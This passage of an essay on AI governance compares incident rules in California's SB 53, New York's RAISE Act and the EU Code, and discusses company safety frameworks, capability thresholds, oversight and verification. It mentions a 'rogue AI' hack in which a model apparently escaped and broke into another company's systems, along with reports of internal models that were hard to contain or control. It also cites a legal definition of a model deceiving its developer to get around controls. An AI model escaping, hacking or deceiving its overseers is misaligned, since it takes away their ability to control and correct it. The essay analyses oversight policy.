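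The Hugging Face hack was an early test of the law's incident rules. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the hack did not meet the reporting threshold. The law's definition helps to explain why. It counts four kinds of critical incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury;
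- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A model that escapes and breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone can fall outside all four. Yet anyone making a refutable claim that AI can be governed should specify early warnings of this kind. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, says the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead.

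California Attorney General Rob Bonta still opened a formal investigation into OpenAI in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims.

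No court has yet ruled on these allegations. The accusation of deception does not depend on the four definitions, because a statement can be misleading whether or not the hack was serious enough to report. To judge the accusation, a court would have to compare what OpenAI told the public about its safeguards with what it did.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been enforced. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce parts of it, alongside the Attorney General. Private citizens cannot sue under the act, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

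New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days in California. But the 72 hours start only when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A developer that spends a month deciding whether an escape qualifies could report it 33 days after it happened and still be on time. The report must include the date of the incident, so officials could at least see how long the developer took.

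The table compares the three laws as they stood in early December 2026.

| Law | What would show a failure | Who may act | Possible penalty | Enforcement so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with its Code | Poor assessment or reduction of systemic risk, weak security, or a late incident report | The Commission, through the AI Office | Up to the higher of €15 million or 3% of turnover, and restriction or recall of a model | Requests for information, with formal investigations reportedly in preparation |
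| SB 53 | No published framework, failure to follow it, a late incident report, or a materially false statement | California's Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation | The state found the Hugging Face hack below the reporting threshold |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents | A new state office and New York's Attorney General | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None, as it is not yet in force |

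None of these laws sets a maximum failure rate for a developer's oversight. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a similar law. It defends the approach these laws take, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The outdated stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports this argument. But a law can avoid becoming outdated by setting a procedure instead of numbers. For example, it could require each company to publish its own failure rate in advance and have outsiders check it.

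### Thresholds in company frameworks

SB 53 lets companies decide what to promise, so a lot depends on what they write in their frameworks. These usually describe a dangerous capability and the safeguards the company needs once a model has it. Some of these capability thresholds come with a measurement, but most leave the company to judge whether a model has reached them.

Some thresholds in OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework are easier to measure than others. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The framework gives no score that would settle whether help is "meaningful", so OpenAI's leaders decide after an internal group reviews the evidence. One sign of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement is more measurable. A model shows it by bringing about a generation of progress in a fifth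 of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. Outsiders could check this if they had the dates, but only months after the acceleration began, which is late for a warning.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro showed that the company has tests without a pass mark. The lower threshold in its April 2026 framework also depends on judgement, because two honest people with the same results could disagree about whether Google can "rule out" a serious loss of human control. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the company's threshold for automated research.

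Judgement is not always worse than a fixed score, which can go out of date within a year or which a developer can train a model to reach. But a company that relies on judgement could write down beforehand who will judge, what evidence they will see and how many of them must agree. For example, Anthropic could have said that the threshold would be reached if four of the 16 employees put the chance above 20%. It would then have had no reason to go back to the five who gave alarming answers.

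### Promises missed and changed

Companies have missed or changed some of their commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It said that it had used the extra time to improve them and that the risk was minimal. We know about this trivial lapse because Anthropic had promised to test at fixed intervals and then reported that it had missed a deadline.

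A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train models beyond certain capabilities unless it already had adequate safeguards. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that it would help nobody for Anthropic to stop training while others went ahead. He may be right, since a pause by the most careful company could leave the lead to less careful ones. But the old pledge was one of the few in the industry that a single event, training such a model without the safeguards, could have refuted. Anthropic withdrew the pledge openly, so nobody can call later training a breach of it.

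OpenAI's framework similarly lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to say so publicly if it does this, and to check that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A critic who wants to show that OpenAI broke its framework may therefore also have to show what its competitors were doing.

In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment because OpenAI had treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their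 own for long periods, which it thought this model could not do. It said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

OpenAI may well have intended this reading from the start. But it explained the ambiguity when it had a model to release, and by then each reading would have affected the company differently. It would be easier to hold a company to its framework if someone outside the company had applied the wording to a few hypothetical cases beforehand and published the results.

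### Claude Mythos 5.2 and sudden jumps

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and judged that it had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel chemical or biological weapons. The company had already treated an earlier model, Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, which covers weapons that are not novel. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

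Suppose a company measures this ability on a scale where 80 is dangerous, and sets its limit at 70 to leave a safety margin. Its last three models scored 60, 64 and 68. If progress continues at four points per model, the next one will score 72, and the company will have time to strengthen its safeguards before any model reaches 80. But if the next model reaches 85, it passes both thresholds, and the company finds out only after training it, when employees may already be using it. If the test's hardest questions only measure ability up to 75, the company may not find out that the model has passed 80.

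The Code requires a safety margin for reasons like this, and tells companies to allow for later improvements and for tests that miss some of what a model can do. The margin is enough only if it is larger than the jumps in capability. The Code also requires forecasts, which could show whether it is. A company whose models have repeatedly reached a tier sooner than it predicted should not expect much warning next time.

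Anthropic's judgement is hard to disprove from experience, because the clearest evidence against it would be someone using the model to make a new weapon. It would be safer for outside biologists to set a new task, agree with Anthropic on a result that would count as crossing the threshold, and then run the test.

### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is an example of a promise that rules out very little. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. The Next Web reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

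A signatory that released a powerful model without outside testing could say that testing was not appropriate in that case. If it shared an alert about a serious incident after six months, it would have broken no deadline. The Code also uses the word "appropriate" often, but a signatory of the Code that reports a cyberattack on the sixth day is clearly late.

The Paris Call may still do some good, for example by leading to a stricter agreement or giving officials in different countries a reason to talk. But its signatures are not evidence that a particular model is governable.

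### What employees know and regulators do not

A deadline or threshold is useful only if someone can check whether a company has missed it, and for the strongest models the companies hold nearly all the evidence. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

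Staff doubts about unreleased models count more directly against a claim that the companies can control everything they build than against a claim that they release only safe models. They do not refute the second claim, since it covers only released models. It is also unclear whether "many employees" means 30 people or 1,000, and outsiders cannot see the test results that worried them.

The laws only partly cover models that companies keep internal. The Code requires a company to send the AI Office a full report before it puts a model on the market, so an internal model may never get one. California's SB 53 covers more, because the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up a way to receive developers' assessments of catastrophic risk, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* notes. These assessments include risks from internal use. SB 53 also lets whistleblowers sue if their employer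 retaliates, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

Surveying staff would be a cheaper way to get evidence. The Code mentions anonymous surveys as a sign of a healthy company, but those surveys are about whether employees feel comfortable raising concerns. An outside body could instead ask everyone who has worked with a model how likely they think it is to cause a specified harm within a year, and publish the distribution of answers. Employees can be wrong, and some may exaggerate or play down a danger, but the company could not follow up only the answers it disliked.

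### Should the judge be outside the company?

In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk describes an open letter that objects to the AI Act's reliance on companies' own declarations. Several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the EU to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in evaluations.

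Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes further and argues that a company overseeing its own AI is not governing it at all, because judging requires authority that does not come from the party being judged. He compares this to a football team officiating its own match, which he says doesn't count even as bad refereeing. He thinks existing laws have the same flaw, since regulators learn about AI systems through the companies' reports and cooperation. He proposes a separate layer that would monitor a system as it runs. Outside authorities could see the system's behaviour, and the layer's own decisions would be open to inspection.

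Sawaf's definition is too strict, because it rules out cases where self-judgement works. Players of ultimate frisbee, for example, call their own fouls even at world championships. Whether self-judgement works depends on what is at stake and on whether other people can see what happens. AI companies have billions of dollars at stake and few people can see what they do, so Sawaf's worry is justified.

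Sawaf also treats bank supervision as a model of outside access, but under the Basel rules banks count their own exceptions. A regulator can get useful evidence from a company with an interest in the result if the rules make the evidence hard to omit. The Commission has been able to demand access to models since August, so it is no longer true that European regulators have no right to look inside. So far it has relied on written questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits Sawaf's description better.

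Medicines regulation puts more of the burden on the company. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration require a company to test a drug and get approval before selling it. The regulator sees the trials and their results at roughly the same time as the company does. It usually sets a stricter standard than the company would, which gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly.

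Carpenter and Ezell doubt that this would transfer easily to AI. A drug is a specific molecule, while a developer can change a model or build it into many different products. Regulators know fairly well which organs a drug might damage and how to estimate the odds, but they know much less about how an AI model might cause harm. A company would also struggle to test a drug on people in secret, whereas it can train a model and use it internally for months without outsiders noticing. A veto on release would do nothing about dangers that arise earlier, as in the Hugging Face hack.

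### When the claims that can be checked are the wrong ones

Outside verification has its own drawbacks. Researchers have developed cryptographic and statistical methods that let a company prove a particular claim without revealing its trade secrets. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, argue that these methods rely on unexamined assumptions to turn complicated governance problems into computations. They think this creates loopholes for dishonest developers and leads people to trust the process too much.

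For example, a company might prove that the model it sells is the same one that passed a safety test. The proof would rule out testing one model and selling another, but it would be just as valid if the test were useless. If regulators accepted only claims that could be verified like this, companies would have a reason to offer many small, provable claims and say nothing about whether their models might deceive people. The audit gap described earlier is the difference between legal requirements for models and what outside testers can check. Regulators could close it by requiring less, even if testers could check no more than before.

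This is a good reason to keep the broad duty, but I don't think it is a good reason to give up on verification, since claims that nobody can check are even easier to exploit. The EU's rules already keep such a duty to some extent, because a company that follows every measure in the Code may still have to answer for breaking Article 55. California's ban on misleading statements works similarly, since a company can mislead people with statements that are each true.

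Verification also needs protection from the company being checked. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of its risk report, although it did not use that right. When outside evaluators test models already on the market, the Code lets signatories delay publication by at most 30 business days in most cases, and forbids retaliation against evaluators who follow certain rules. It also requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random examples from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five examples would expose a completely broken test, but could easily miss occasional errors. If one answer in 50 was wrongly marked as safe, all five examples would look fine about 90% of the time, and the AI Office would need around 150 for a 95% chance of seeing an error.
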